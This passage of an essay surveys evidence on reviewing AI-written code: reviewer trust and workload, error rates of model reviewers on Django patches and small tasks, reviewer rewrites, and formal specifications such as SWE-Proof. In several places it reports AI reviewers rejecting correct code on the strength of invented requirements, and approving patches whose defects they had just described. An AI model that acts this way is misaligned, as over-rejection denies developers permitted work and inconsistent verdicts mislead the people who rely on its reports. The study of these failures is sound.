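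Most of these "defects" are not logic errors like the one in `split`. Cotroneo and colleagues counted warnings from static analysers, tools that check code for a fixed list of patterns without running it. They sorted the warnings into general categories. The examples they give for "Algorithm", the category whose name suggests logic errors, are warnings about too many nested blocks and too many branches. These indicate that code is complicated, not that it gives a wrong answer. A static analyser might flag the capital W in `split`, a matter of style that the researchers excluded, but it would be very unlikely to report the −1.

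The comparison may also partly reflect how people and models wrote the code. Developers wrote the human functions for real projects, where code accumulates special cases over the years. The models wrote theirs in one go from a short description, and produced about half as many lines. A person given the same description might also write something short with an unused argument. Improta and colleagues checked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks and found warnings for about two thirds of its solutions, but they had chosen those tasks because such problems were common in them.

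Other studies find that machines and people make many of the same mistakes. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fan and others which found that code from Codex shares common mistakes with human code. Tambon and colleagues also included Codex among their three models, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the disagreement. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested how well models complete real code at bug-prone places. GPT-4o gave a correct or nearly correct completion 32.42 per cent of the time, and reproduced the original bug exactly 27.84 per cent of the time. It may have memorized some of those bugs in training, but a reviewer would still see a human mistake. Coding agents in the interceptor experiment also went wrong mainly in geometry, as the students had in 1986.

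*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in models' solutions to programming problems than in human ones. But a lower bug count doesn't rule out mistakes that reviewers don't expect.

The evidence that machine-written code differs from human-written code is good for surface features and weak for logic errors, and most of it comes from models that are old by late-2026 standards. Reviewers may not need to settle the question, because the most distinctively machine-like mistakes are often easy to find. A call to a function that doesn't exist, for example, usually fails as soon as it runs. Mistakes about what the code should do can be harder to handle. Gao and colleagues found that some semantically complex or domain-specific problems in generated code are hard to fix automatically and still need a person. An error can also be unfamiliar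 to a particular reviewer even if people have made it for decades.

### Reviewing code labelled as AI-written

Reviewers might read code more carefully if they believe that a model wrote it. Khojah and colleagues designed their eye-tracking experiment to separate the effect of this belief from the quality of the code. They made four files of about 77 lines each from Python code that people had written for two open-source projects before October 2021. They chose seven passages and showed each one with a label to some participants and without a label to others. The label attributed the passage to an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Each of the 32 participants reviewed all four files, two of them with labels, and had up to ten minutes per file.

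The eye tracker recorded how long each person's gaze rested on the labelled passages and how far it jumped between pauses. Short jumps usually mean line-by-line reading, while long ones suggest skimming.

Participants looked at the code for longer when it had a label. On a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, the label added about 5 seconds. On a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent. The label made little difference on very short passages. The length of the jumps didn't change, although many participants said that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

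Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers gave the code more time but not more scrutiny. Their conclusion depends on jump length being a good measure of scrutiny. A person who looks at the same lines for longer may be thinking harder about them, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The files contained deliberately inserted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many the participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

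In interviews afterwards, 20 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 (37.5 per cent) said they had changed their criteria depending on how much they trusted AI. Those with more trust expected few logic errors and focused on readability and consistency with the surrounding code. One test manager said that AI makes more quality problems than people do but fewer logic errors. Those with less trust focused on logic, and one developer suspected that AI-written code might pass the tests and still be logically wrong. The recorded eye movements of the 12 who changed their criteria didn't clearly differ from those of the other 20, so it is uncertain how much their reading differed. But if reviewers do what they say, one who trusts AI may be checking the style of `split` when its logic is wrong.

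Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven used it as documentation to understand the code, and two did both. Checking the code against the prompt is closer to the purpose of a review. Someone who reads the prompt as documentation may assume it describes what the code does. Either way, the reviewer can only compare the code with what the prompt includes, and a request for `split` probably wouldn't mention negative parts.

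### How many planted errors reviewers find

Few controlled experiments have measured how many logic errors people find in machine-written code. The clearest example is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, much longer than many reviews at work take.

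The contractors found substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than either an ordinary version of ChatGPT or a model trained to criticize code. The choice of bugs should have favoured the human reviewers, because OpenAI had asked the contractors who inserted the bugs to check that a model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the reviewers' results, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of the subject or of a particular code library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

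This is evidence that a long, paid review by a fairly experienced programmer can miss planted errors, but it doesn't give a miss rate for other teams. The contractors weren't maintaining the code and may have known less about its purpose than a colleague would. OpenAI also sells models, although it acknowledges in the paper that some people could surely outperform them.

The experiment had a second set of bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. These were more natural than the inserted ones but typically easier for people to spot, as one would expect, since a person had already found and reported each of them. Any collection of errors that reviewers have found has the same bias towards errors people can spot. A team can learn a lot from its past reviews about the faults its members notice, but those records contain no direct information about the faults they missed.

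### The load on reviewers

Reviewers also have more code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that are added to the shared code) per engineer. The company reached that goal after ten months, by which time it was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written.

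The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled much of the gap with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
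| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that had no human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Since the total number of changes had also tripled, the number without review rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

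He and colleagues found no sign of falling quality in the measures they had. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly across the company, and the share among a developer's own changes did not rise when that developer adopted AI. Developers also did not follow their AI-labelled changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. This counts against the simple view that more AI-written code and less human review quickly lead to more failures.

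It doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. As at Google, reversals reflect only the problems that engineers notice, and the researchers say their measures also miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The changes the company labelled may also have been safer to begin with. Another possible explanation is that human reviews never caught many serious faults. If most review comments concern structure and documentation, having fewer comments would make the code harder to work with long before it made the code fail more often.

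The results also don't suggest that reviewers at this company approved AI-written code without careful review. When the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month and allowed for the size of the change, AI-labelled changes were as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first review to merging. This agrees with the longer viewing times in the eye-tracking experiment.

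*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80 per cent of those without detected AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Compared with the rate for all changes in early 2024, reviewers in June 2026 wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent as many on other changes. Because comments fell on both, misplaced trust in AI can't be the whole explanation. Workload probably contributes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

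He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review coverage and depth as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. Companies would then at least know which code no one had reviewed.

### A review procedure

A reviewer who can't read everything closely can still make unfamiliar errors easier to notice. The four-step procedure below follows from the evidence, but no study described here has tested it as a whole, and some steps have stronger support than others.

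The reviewer should list the expected behaviours before reading the code. For `split`, these might be that the parts add up to the total, that nobody gets a negative part of a payment, and that each part is within a cent of the exact share. The reviewer then looks for the code that guarantees each item. The last line of `split` guarantees the first, but no line guarantees the second, so the reviewer can see from the list that code is missing.

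This step has indirect experimental support. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments on AI decision aids in which people overrelied on the AI less often when they had to engage with the task before seeing its answer, though this took more effort. The experiments concerned decision aids in general, so the size of any benefit for code review is unknown.

Next, the reviewer should ask the author or the model for the reason behind each step that isn't obvious. This is untested as a way of finding logic errors, and the same research found that explanations can increase people's reliance on an AI whether or not it is right. The bad rewrite of the plagiarism detector came with a detailed explanation that its author found plausible. It is therefore better to ask for a claim that can be checked. If the reviewer asks why the last recipient can always absorb the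 difference, the answer may be that rounding is never off by more than a cent in total. An example with four recipients is enough to show that this is false.

The reviewer should also work through a few odd inputs by hand, such as a total of zero, a refund, or fewer cents than recipients. Splitting 2 cents over four equal weights would expose the −1. None of these studies tested working through inputs by hand as a review technique. Running the function would be quicker and give the same result, but tracing it by hand makes the reviewer read lines they would otherwise recognize and skip, and shows where the answer went wrong.

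Finally, authors should keep changes small. The evidence for this is also indirect. In the eye-tracking experiment, the label added more time on complex passages, and Khojah and colleagues suggest that companies limit the size of AI-written changes and discourage generating whole files. They did not compare how many faults people find in small and large changes. Small changes can also hide a fault that appears only when they are combined. If one pull request had added the rounding formula to `split` and another had added the adjustment a week later, a reviewer could reasonably have approved both.

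## Using AI models as reviewers

The software company whose pull requests tripled added AI reviewers, as companies tend to do when they have more changes than people can read. A model can read every line of every change, so it might notice the missing limit in `split` that a hurried person would overlook. Whether a team can rely on its approval depends on how often it approves faulty code and how often it rejects correct code.

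### What a model reviewer sees and returns

A model reviewer needs the changed code and, ideally, a statement of what the code is for. Some reviewers see only the changed lines, while others can search the rest of the program. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), the reviewers could read all the code before and after a change, but could report only problems that the change had introduced or exposed. They had no editing tools, so they couldn't alter the code.

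Some reviewers can also run code, so they could call `split` with 2 cents and four equal weights and see the −1. Those that can only read the code have to work out the arithmetic themselves. But a model that can run code may not do so often. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that the best of their reviewers ran code in only 9.7 per cent of its steps and spent most of the others reading and searching.

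A reviewer may return comments, a corrected program, or a verdict of pass or fail. If a change can't go ahead without a pass, the reviewer acts as a gate.

A gate's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong changes that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct changes that it fails. A team needs to know both, since a reviewer that passes everything never rejects correct code.

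### Claude 5.5 models and 90 Django patches

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues measured both errors on the 90 Django patches whose labels they had rechecked. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but by the corrected labels 35 were correct and 55 wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and two cheaper models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

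The reviewer got the issue text and a copy of Django with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the tests used for grading. It was instructed to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
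|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

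All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, but Opus improved very little from medium to high. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without using its reasoning step, and six of those were wrong.

Across the nine settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 163 of those reviews, the feedback included a specific functional concern, but the model accepted the patch anyway. In 111, the feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. For example, a reviewer might point out that a patch fails on passwords that aren't text but conclude that the issue doesn't require the patch to handle them.

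That decision may often have been reasonable, because 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed tests that may require more than the issue does. Without those patches, the results no longer clearly show that high effort is better than low. The issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches, and Opus accepted two of them at low effort and one at medium or high. Six patches are too few to estimate a rate, but the 45 per cent figure may well make the reviewer look worse than it is. Opus itself judged what the issues required, Claude models classified the feedback, and no person checked either.

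Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses a model to review code before it goes into the shared repository. The results don't make that kind of product look good, so the conflict of interest is less worrying. Only the Opus part was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before running it. They also corrected the labels after seeing the verdicts, although the original labels lead to the same conclusions about effort.

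All the patches came from one public project, which Opus partly remembered. Given only the text of an issue, it reproduced about two thirds of the lines in the official fix that weren't in that text. Remembering the fix didn't seem to help it review patches. At medium effort, Opus accepted 64 per cent of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix, and 27 per cent when it could recall only part. When it could recall the whole fix, it may have compared the patch with its memory instead of the issue, or those issues may have been harder to review. The rates could be quite different for a company's private code.

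### The arithmetic of a review gate

A team that uses a gate mainly wants to know how many of the accepted changes are wrong. This depends on the share of wrong changes coming in, w, as well as the false acceptance rate, a, and the false rejection rate, r:

share wrong among accepted = w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − r)).

Shen and colleagues take w as 16.7 per cent, the share of passing Django patches that the SWE-ABS tests reject. For Opus at high effort, a is 25/55 and r is 2/35. Out of 1,000 patches, the gate would handle them like this:

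| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 76 | 91 | 167 |
| Correct | 785 | 48 | 833 |
| Total | 861 | 139 | 1,000 |

Of the 861 accepted patches, 76 (8.8 per cent) are wrong, so the gate reduces the chance that a patch is wrong from about one in six to one in eleven. At low effort, 12.5 per cent of accepted patches would be wrong.

The same reviewer's results would vary greatly with the share of incoming patches that are wrong. If half were wrong, 32.5 per cent of the accepted patches would be wrong too. If only 5 per cent were wrong, 2.5 per cent of the accepted patches would be wrong, but two thirds of the rejected patches would be correct. People will probably start to ignore rejections once they find that most are mistaken.

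The calculation also mixes two sets of labels, because the 16.7 per cent comes from the original SWE-ABS labels and the error rates come from the corrected ones. If the corrections to the 90 patches were typical, about 23 per cent of incoming patches and about one in eight accepted patches would be wrong. These estimates depend heavily on three patches whose labels changed from correct to wrong.

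Adding a second reviewer helps less than expected because both reviewers often accept the same wrong patches. Of 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort accepted 47 per cent and Haiku at high effort accepted 51 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, both would have accepted 24 per cent of the patches, but they both accepted 21, or 38 per cent, which is another case of common-mode failure. Asking the same model again may help even less, since Opus didn't change its verdict on any of the 20 patches it reviewed twice at high effort.

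### When the reviewer rewrites the code

A reviewer that returns a corrected program can repair faults but can also break working code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (July 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues counted both outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 contest problems, then reviewed their own programs and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the program but could not run anything.

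| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Fixed | Broken | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |

Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's code but not the reverse. A simpler reading of their results is that Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, since no combination did better than Claude alone. Claude's drafts also included only ten failing programs for a reviewer to fix, and 106 working ones it could break. GPT-5.5 broke 12 per cent of Claude's working programs but only 7 per cent of its own, so the number of working programs doesn't fully explain the damage.

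The instructions probably made unnecessary rewrites more likely, because the reviewer had to return a complete program even if it found nothing wrong. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working way of finding the median of a sliding window of numbers with a more elaborate method that failed the hidden tests. Claude repaired one draft without changing its logic, just by removing formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading it.

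The study covers only two models and short, self-contained problems, so the ranking may not hold for other models or other kinds of problems. But a team should treat a reviewer's rewrite as new code and test it again, even if the reviewer is the better model.

### When the reviewer rejects correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found far more false rejections than Shen and colleagues did. In March 2026, Jin and Chen gave five models over 700 small Python tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. The models could not run the code. They answered with only a yes or no, with an explanation as well, or with an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

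The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

| Reviewer | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

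Asking for an explanation and a fix, rather than a verdict alone, led every model to reject more correct programs on all three sets. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects, and led Mistral to reject fewer correct programs. The longer instructions also tended to make models accept fewer faulty programs. On HumanEval, the number of faulty programs GPT-4o accepted fell from four to zero, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120.

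Nearly half of the explanations for false rejections claimed a logic error, often without an example that anyone could check. Another 14 per cent relied on a requirement that the model had added. Some explanations contradicted the verdict. In those cases, Gemini usually passed the program while describing a defect, much as the Claude reviewers did with the Django patches. GPT-4o usually rejected the program although its explanation supported passing it.

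Jin and Chen then used the proposed fix to check the rejection. They ran the original program and the fix on the same tests, and overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix behaved the same or failed. This lowered the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8 to 16.3 per cent. Some of that improvement follows from the choice of tests, which included the benchmark's own, because a correct program should pass those. A team with weaker tests would risk overturning correct rejections.

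These models are old by late-2026 standards, and the programs were small. The Claude 5.5 reviewers rejected only 6 to 20 per cent of the correct patches, but they could also run code and were told to ignore minor problems. The two studies don't show which of these differences explains the lower rate, so a team that changes its reviewer's instructions should measure both error rates again.

### How many known bugs reviewers find

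Other studies give the reviewer a change that introduced a known bug and check whether its comments mention that bug. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried this with 174 changes to Python projects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 per cent, although 78 per cent of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judges a reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible could therefore badly overestimate how many bugs it finds.

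Yang and colleagues found much higher rates with newer models on 1,000 changes to public projects. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the bug in its five most important comments 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 47.7 per cent for Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0 per cent of 265 security flaws, and the tested models combined found 91.3 per cent. Several reviewers may therefore be more useful for listing possible problems than for voting on a verdict, though someone has to sort through all their comments.

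Opus 5 found a smaller share, 64.2 per cent, of the bugs that had got past the original human review, and this is the most relevant figure for a release. Those bugs made up half of Yang and colleagues' collection. Detection was also worse for large changes and for bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines, and fell by up to 25.5 per cent on a large company's private code. Misleading comments or descriptions fooled some AI reviewers, as they do people.

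These collections, like a team's own review records, contain only bugs that somebody noticed, so the studies can't measure how well a model finds unknown unknowns.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human review, partly on the basis of their rising scores on SWE-bench. Those scores count patches that look plausible but are wrong as successes, so they are weak support for letting a model's approval replace a person's. Yang and colleagues conclude that people should stay involved. Pereira and colleagues conclude that model reviewers should assist human reviewers rather than control what goes into the shared code.

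### What an approval is worth

A model reviewer is most useful for finding possible faults with little effort before a person looks at the change. Its best comments include an input and the wrong result, because anyone can run that case and add it to the tests. For example, if a reviewer reports that `split(2, [1, 1, 1, 1])` returns a negative part, a developer can run the call to check instead of relying on the reviewer's judgement. In the Django experiment, 216 of the 232 rejecting reviews included a concrete example or a command that the reviewer had run.

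People should also read the comments on changes that the model approves. The Django reviewers accepted 290 of the 495 wrong patches (59 per cent), counting each patch once per setting. If they had sent every patch with a specific functional concern to a person, they would have passed only 127 (26 per cent) without referring them to a person. Shen and colleagues did not count how often the reviewers raised such concerns about correct patches, so the extra work for people is unknown.

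An approval means that a particular model, given particular instructions, reported no problem that it rated serious enough to block the change. This makes the code less likely to be wrong, but a team can estimate how much less likely only by testing the reviewer on past faults in the team's own code. An approval doesn't show that the code is correct on inputs the review didn't cover, or that the request was right. If the request says weights but the requester meant percentages, a reviewer that compares `split` with the request has no basis for rejecting it.

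## Writing a specification that says what is wanted

A reviewer can check `split` only against what somebody has written down, which so far is one sentence about dividing a total in proportion to some weights. A more exact specification gives people, tests and models something better to compare the code with, but the specification can also be wrong.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification of a function usually has two parts. The precondition is a condition on the inputs, and the postcondition is a condition that the result has to meet whenever the inputs meet theirs. If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and C the code, then C meets the specification when

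for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, C(x)) is true.

If an input fails the precondition, the code may do anything, including crash. A reasonable precondition for `split` is that the total and the weights are not negative and the weights do not sum to zero. This makes the caller responsible for avoiding the division by zero.

People can write these conditions in ordinary language, as checks that run with the program, or in a logic that a proof tool can read. *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats the checkable forms as a range, from tests to complete formal specifications. A team can therefore be exact about the parts of a request that are easiest to misread and leave the rest informal.

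### Three specifications of `split`

The faulty code always meets the obvious postcondition, that the parts sum to the total, even when it returns 1, 1, 1, −1.

Adding "no part is negative" rules out that result, but the specification still allows the mutant of `split` that rounds every share down and gives the remainder to the last recipient. Given 3 cents and four equal weights, the mutant returns 0, 0, 0, 3, which has no negative part but gives all the money to one person.

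A better postcondition compares each part with the exact share: the parts sum to the total, and each part is less than one cent from its exact share. If W is the sum of the weights, a part p for a recipient of weight w has to satisfy

|W × p − total × w| < W,

which needs only whole numbers. The table shows what each postcondition does with four results for equal weights.

| Result | Sum only | Sum, and no part negative | Sum, and each part less than one cent off |
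|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents as 1, 1, 1, −1 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3 cents as 0, 0, 0, 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3 cents as 1, 1, 1, 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 cents as 1, 1, 0, 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The one-cent rule already excludes negative parts, so they don't need a separate rule. No exact share is negative here, so a part less than one cent from its share must be greater than −1, and a whole number greater than −1 is at least 0.

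The words "less than" rule out a result that would be accepted by a rule that each part be "within one cent", which most people would take to mean the same thing. The original code splits 1 cent over the weights 1, 1 and 0 into 1, 1 and −1, and −1 is exactly one cent from the last recipient's share of 0.

It also helps to check that correct code can meet the rule. Suppose the code rounds every share down, then gives the leftover cents, one each, to recipients who lost a fraction of a cent. Each of these recipients lost less than a cent, so there are always enough of them for the leftover cents, and no share ends up a full cent off.

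### How specifications go wrong

A specification is too weak if wrong code can meet it, like the rule about sums. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends testing a sorting function by checking that each item is no larger than the next, but a function that always returns an empty list also passes that test. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which two numbers had to have no common factor other than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that they not both be even, so it accepts 3 and 6.

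Specifications that people use as the standard can have the same problem. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a misplaced condition in a benchmark task's reference specification for the area of a triangle. The specification constrained the answer only when the base was zero, so it would accept an area of 999 for a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 3.

A specification is too strong if correct code cannot meet it. For example, `split` cannot keep each part within half a cent of its share when it divides 100 cents over three equal weights, because one part has to be 34 cents. *Verus-SpecGym* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote such a complicated condition for one task that it rejected correct solutions, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler one. A precondition that allows too many inputs has a similar effect. On another task, two models left out a guarantee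 about the input that any proof of the correct answer would need.

A precondition that allows too few inputs is more dangerous. If somebody adds "there are at most two recipients", even the original `split` meets the one-cent rule, because rounding moves the first part by at most half a cent and the second changes by the same amount. A programmer whose proof keeps failing on 2 cents and four weights may well exclude awkward inputs until it succeeds. The proof would be valid but useless to a company that pays four people.

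As an extreme case, Nair and colleagues deliberately wrote a specification whose postcondition classified every example correctly but whose precondition accepted none of the inputs the task required. Scoring only the postcondition would have given it full marks. They did not measure how often models make this mistake.

A specification can also be right about everything it covers and still omit part of the task. The one-cent rule doesn't require a refund to reverse the payment exactly, because it concerns one call at a time. Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, found such an omission when specifying bank transfers with a model's help. The central rule was that a transfer leaves the total amount of money unchanged, much like the rule that parts sum to the total. Farchi proved this rule, but the model's formal specification didn't require the paying account to belong to the user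 named as the payer. The proof couldn't reveal the omission, because taking someone else's money also leaves the total unchanged. Farchi noticed it when reading the specification and added the condition.

The printed proof also treats the paying and receiving accounts as different, although the conditions for a transfer don't require that. If a user moves 10 from an account to itself, the rule gives that account two new balances, one lower by 10 and the other higher by 10.

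### Building SWE-Proof

These examples are small, but a fix in a real program may involve several functions and rely on many more. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They are written in three verification languages: Nagini, which adds conditions to Python, and Velvet and Lean, which are less like Python. For comparison, the paper also gives each specification in structured English.

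In one issue, Matplotlib, a plotting library, cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the bounding box to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch at least one. Without the second requirement, a box that was far too large would satisfy the specification.

Models did most of the construction, in four steps:

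1. An agent reads the issue, the official patch and the hidden tests, and writes a specification. To judge its strength, the agent asks whether code could meet it and still fail one of the tests. It also translates the fixed and the buggy code into the verification language.
2. The fix usually calls functions that it doesn't change, and verifying all of those would take too long. The agent writes an axiom for each one it can't model directly, meaning an assumption about what the function does. A fuzzer then runs the real function to look for violations, and the verifier checks that the axiom is strong enough for the proof.
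3. The specification has to pass mechanical gates. The fixed code must verify and the buggy code must fail. The pipeline also makes small changes to the fixed code, as in mutation testing, and the verifier has to reject at least 80 per cent of these mutants for each issue.
4. Other models attack the result. They look for wrong code that verifies, correct code that doesn't, and axioms that are false. They have to produce a program or an input, which the pipeline runs, because an auditor's opinion alone doesn't count.

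The attacks on the 500 issues left 16,118 trial programs, each with an expected verdict. The verifier returned that verdict every time, partly because any disagreement sent the specification back for revision. The pipeline also compared the formal version of each fix with the real patched function, on about 130 million inputs in all, and found no difference. For Velvet and Lean, it had to use a model's translation into Python, which Ma and colleagues consider the weakest step.

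They then tried 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For 22 of these, they could not build a specification in any of the three languages, mostly because the change only moved or renamed code. In such cases the old and new code compute the same values, so no condition on those values can distinguish the new code from the old.

### Patches that passed the tests but not the audit

Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed the hidden tests on 85.0 per cent of the 500 issues. Model auditors then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the official one. After this audit, 58.2 per cent of the issues still counted as resolved.

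Of the 425 patches that had passed every test, the audit upheld 291 and overturned 134, or about 31.5 per cent. The paper states that the audit overturned 26.8 per cent of the passing patches, but that figure is the difference between 85.0 and 58.2 per cent, which are both percentages of all 500 issues.

That figure is well above the 19.78 per cent that Yu and colleagues found by strengthening the tests, though they studied other models' patches. It probably overestimates the share of wrong patches, because the audit counted any difference in behaviour from the official patch. Shen and colleagues found, on some of the same Django issues, that the issue text often doesn't require the behaviour that differs.

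### Supplied and self-written specifications

The table gives the share of issues on which Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests under different conditions. For the last row, code in the three formal languages also had to verify against the supplied specification and match the submitted patch, and for structured English, the patch also had to pass the audit.

| Condition | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | Structured English |
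|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specification | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Wrote its own specification | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| Received a correct one | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| Received a correct one, stricter check | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 80.0% |

A correct formal specification raised the average from 85.0 to 95.1 per cent. Some of that gain came from being told where the fix belonged, since Opus reached 88.2 per cent when given only the names of the files and functions to change.

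Structured English did even better on the hidden tests. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from describing the desired behaviour exactly, whether or not a machine can check the description. The specifications also contained information that the issue text lacked, because the agents that wrote them had seen the official patch and the tests, which a team writing new code does not have.

Ma and colleagues conclude from the last row that only formal specifications close the gap left by the tests. However, the comparison somewhat favors formal specifications over English ones. A proof covers only the functions that the specification describes, while the audit could count any difference from the official patch, so the formal patches might have lost some points in the same audit.

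Opus's results did not improve when it wrote its own specifications. Writing a specification gave it no new information, so an error about what the issue involved could appear in both the specification and the code. Tests written by the code's author have the same weakness.

To find out what was wrong with such specifications, the researchers had Opus write them from only the issue and the repository. Three model auditors checked each specification for five faults, and it passed if a majority found none. On average, 56 per cent passed. A specification could have more than one fault.

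| | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Silent on part of the task | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Too strong for correct code | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Too weak to exclude wrong code | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Excluded inputs it should cover | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| False axiom about other code | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Incomplete scope was by far the most common fault. Opus was usually right about the functions it described, but it left out others that the fix also had to change. Someone reading such a specification line by line might find nothing wrong.

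When Opus wrote both a specification and a patch, 92.3 per cent of the specifications failed the audit if the patch failed the tests. Even when the patch passed, 50.5 per cent of the specifications failed the audit. Difficult issues may simply lead to both bad specifications and bad patches.

All of these verdicts came from models. The researchers call them evidence rather than proof, and say they could not check everything in the collection by hand. Models that review code tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority of three is weaker evidence than it sounds, and the 56 per cent could be too high or too low.

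### Proofs of weak or copied specifications

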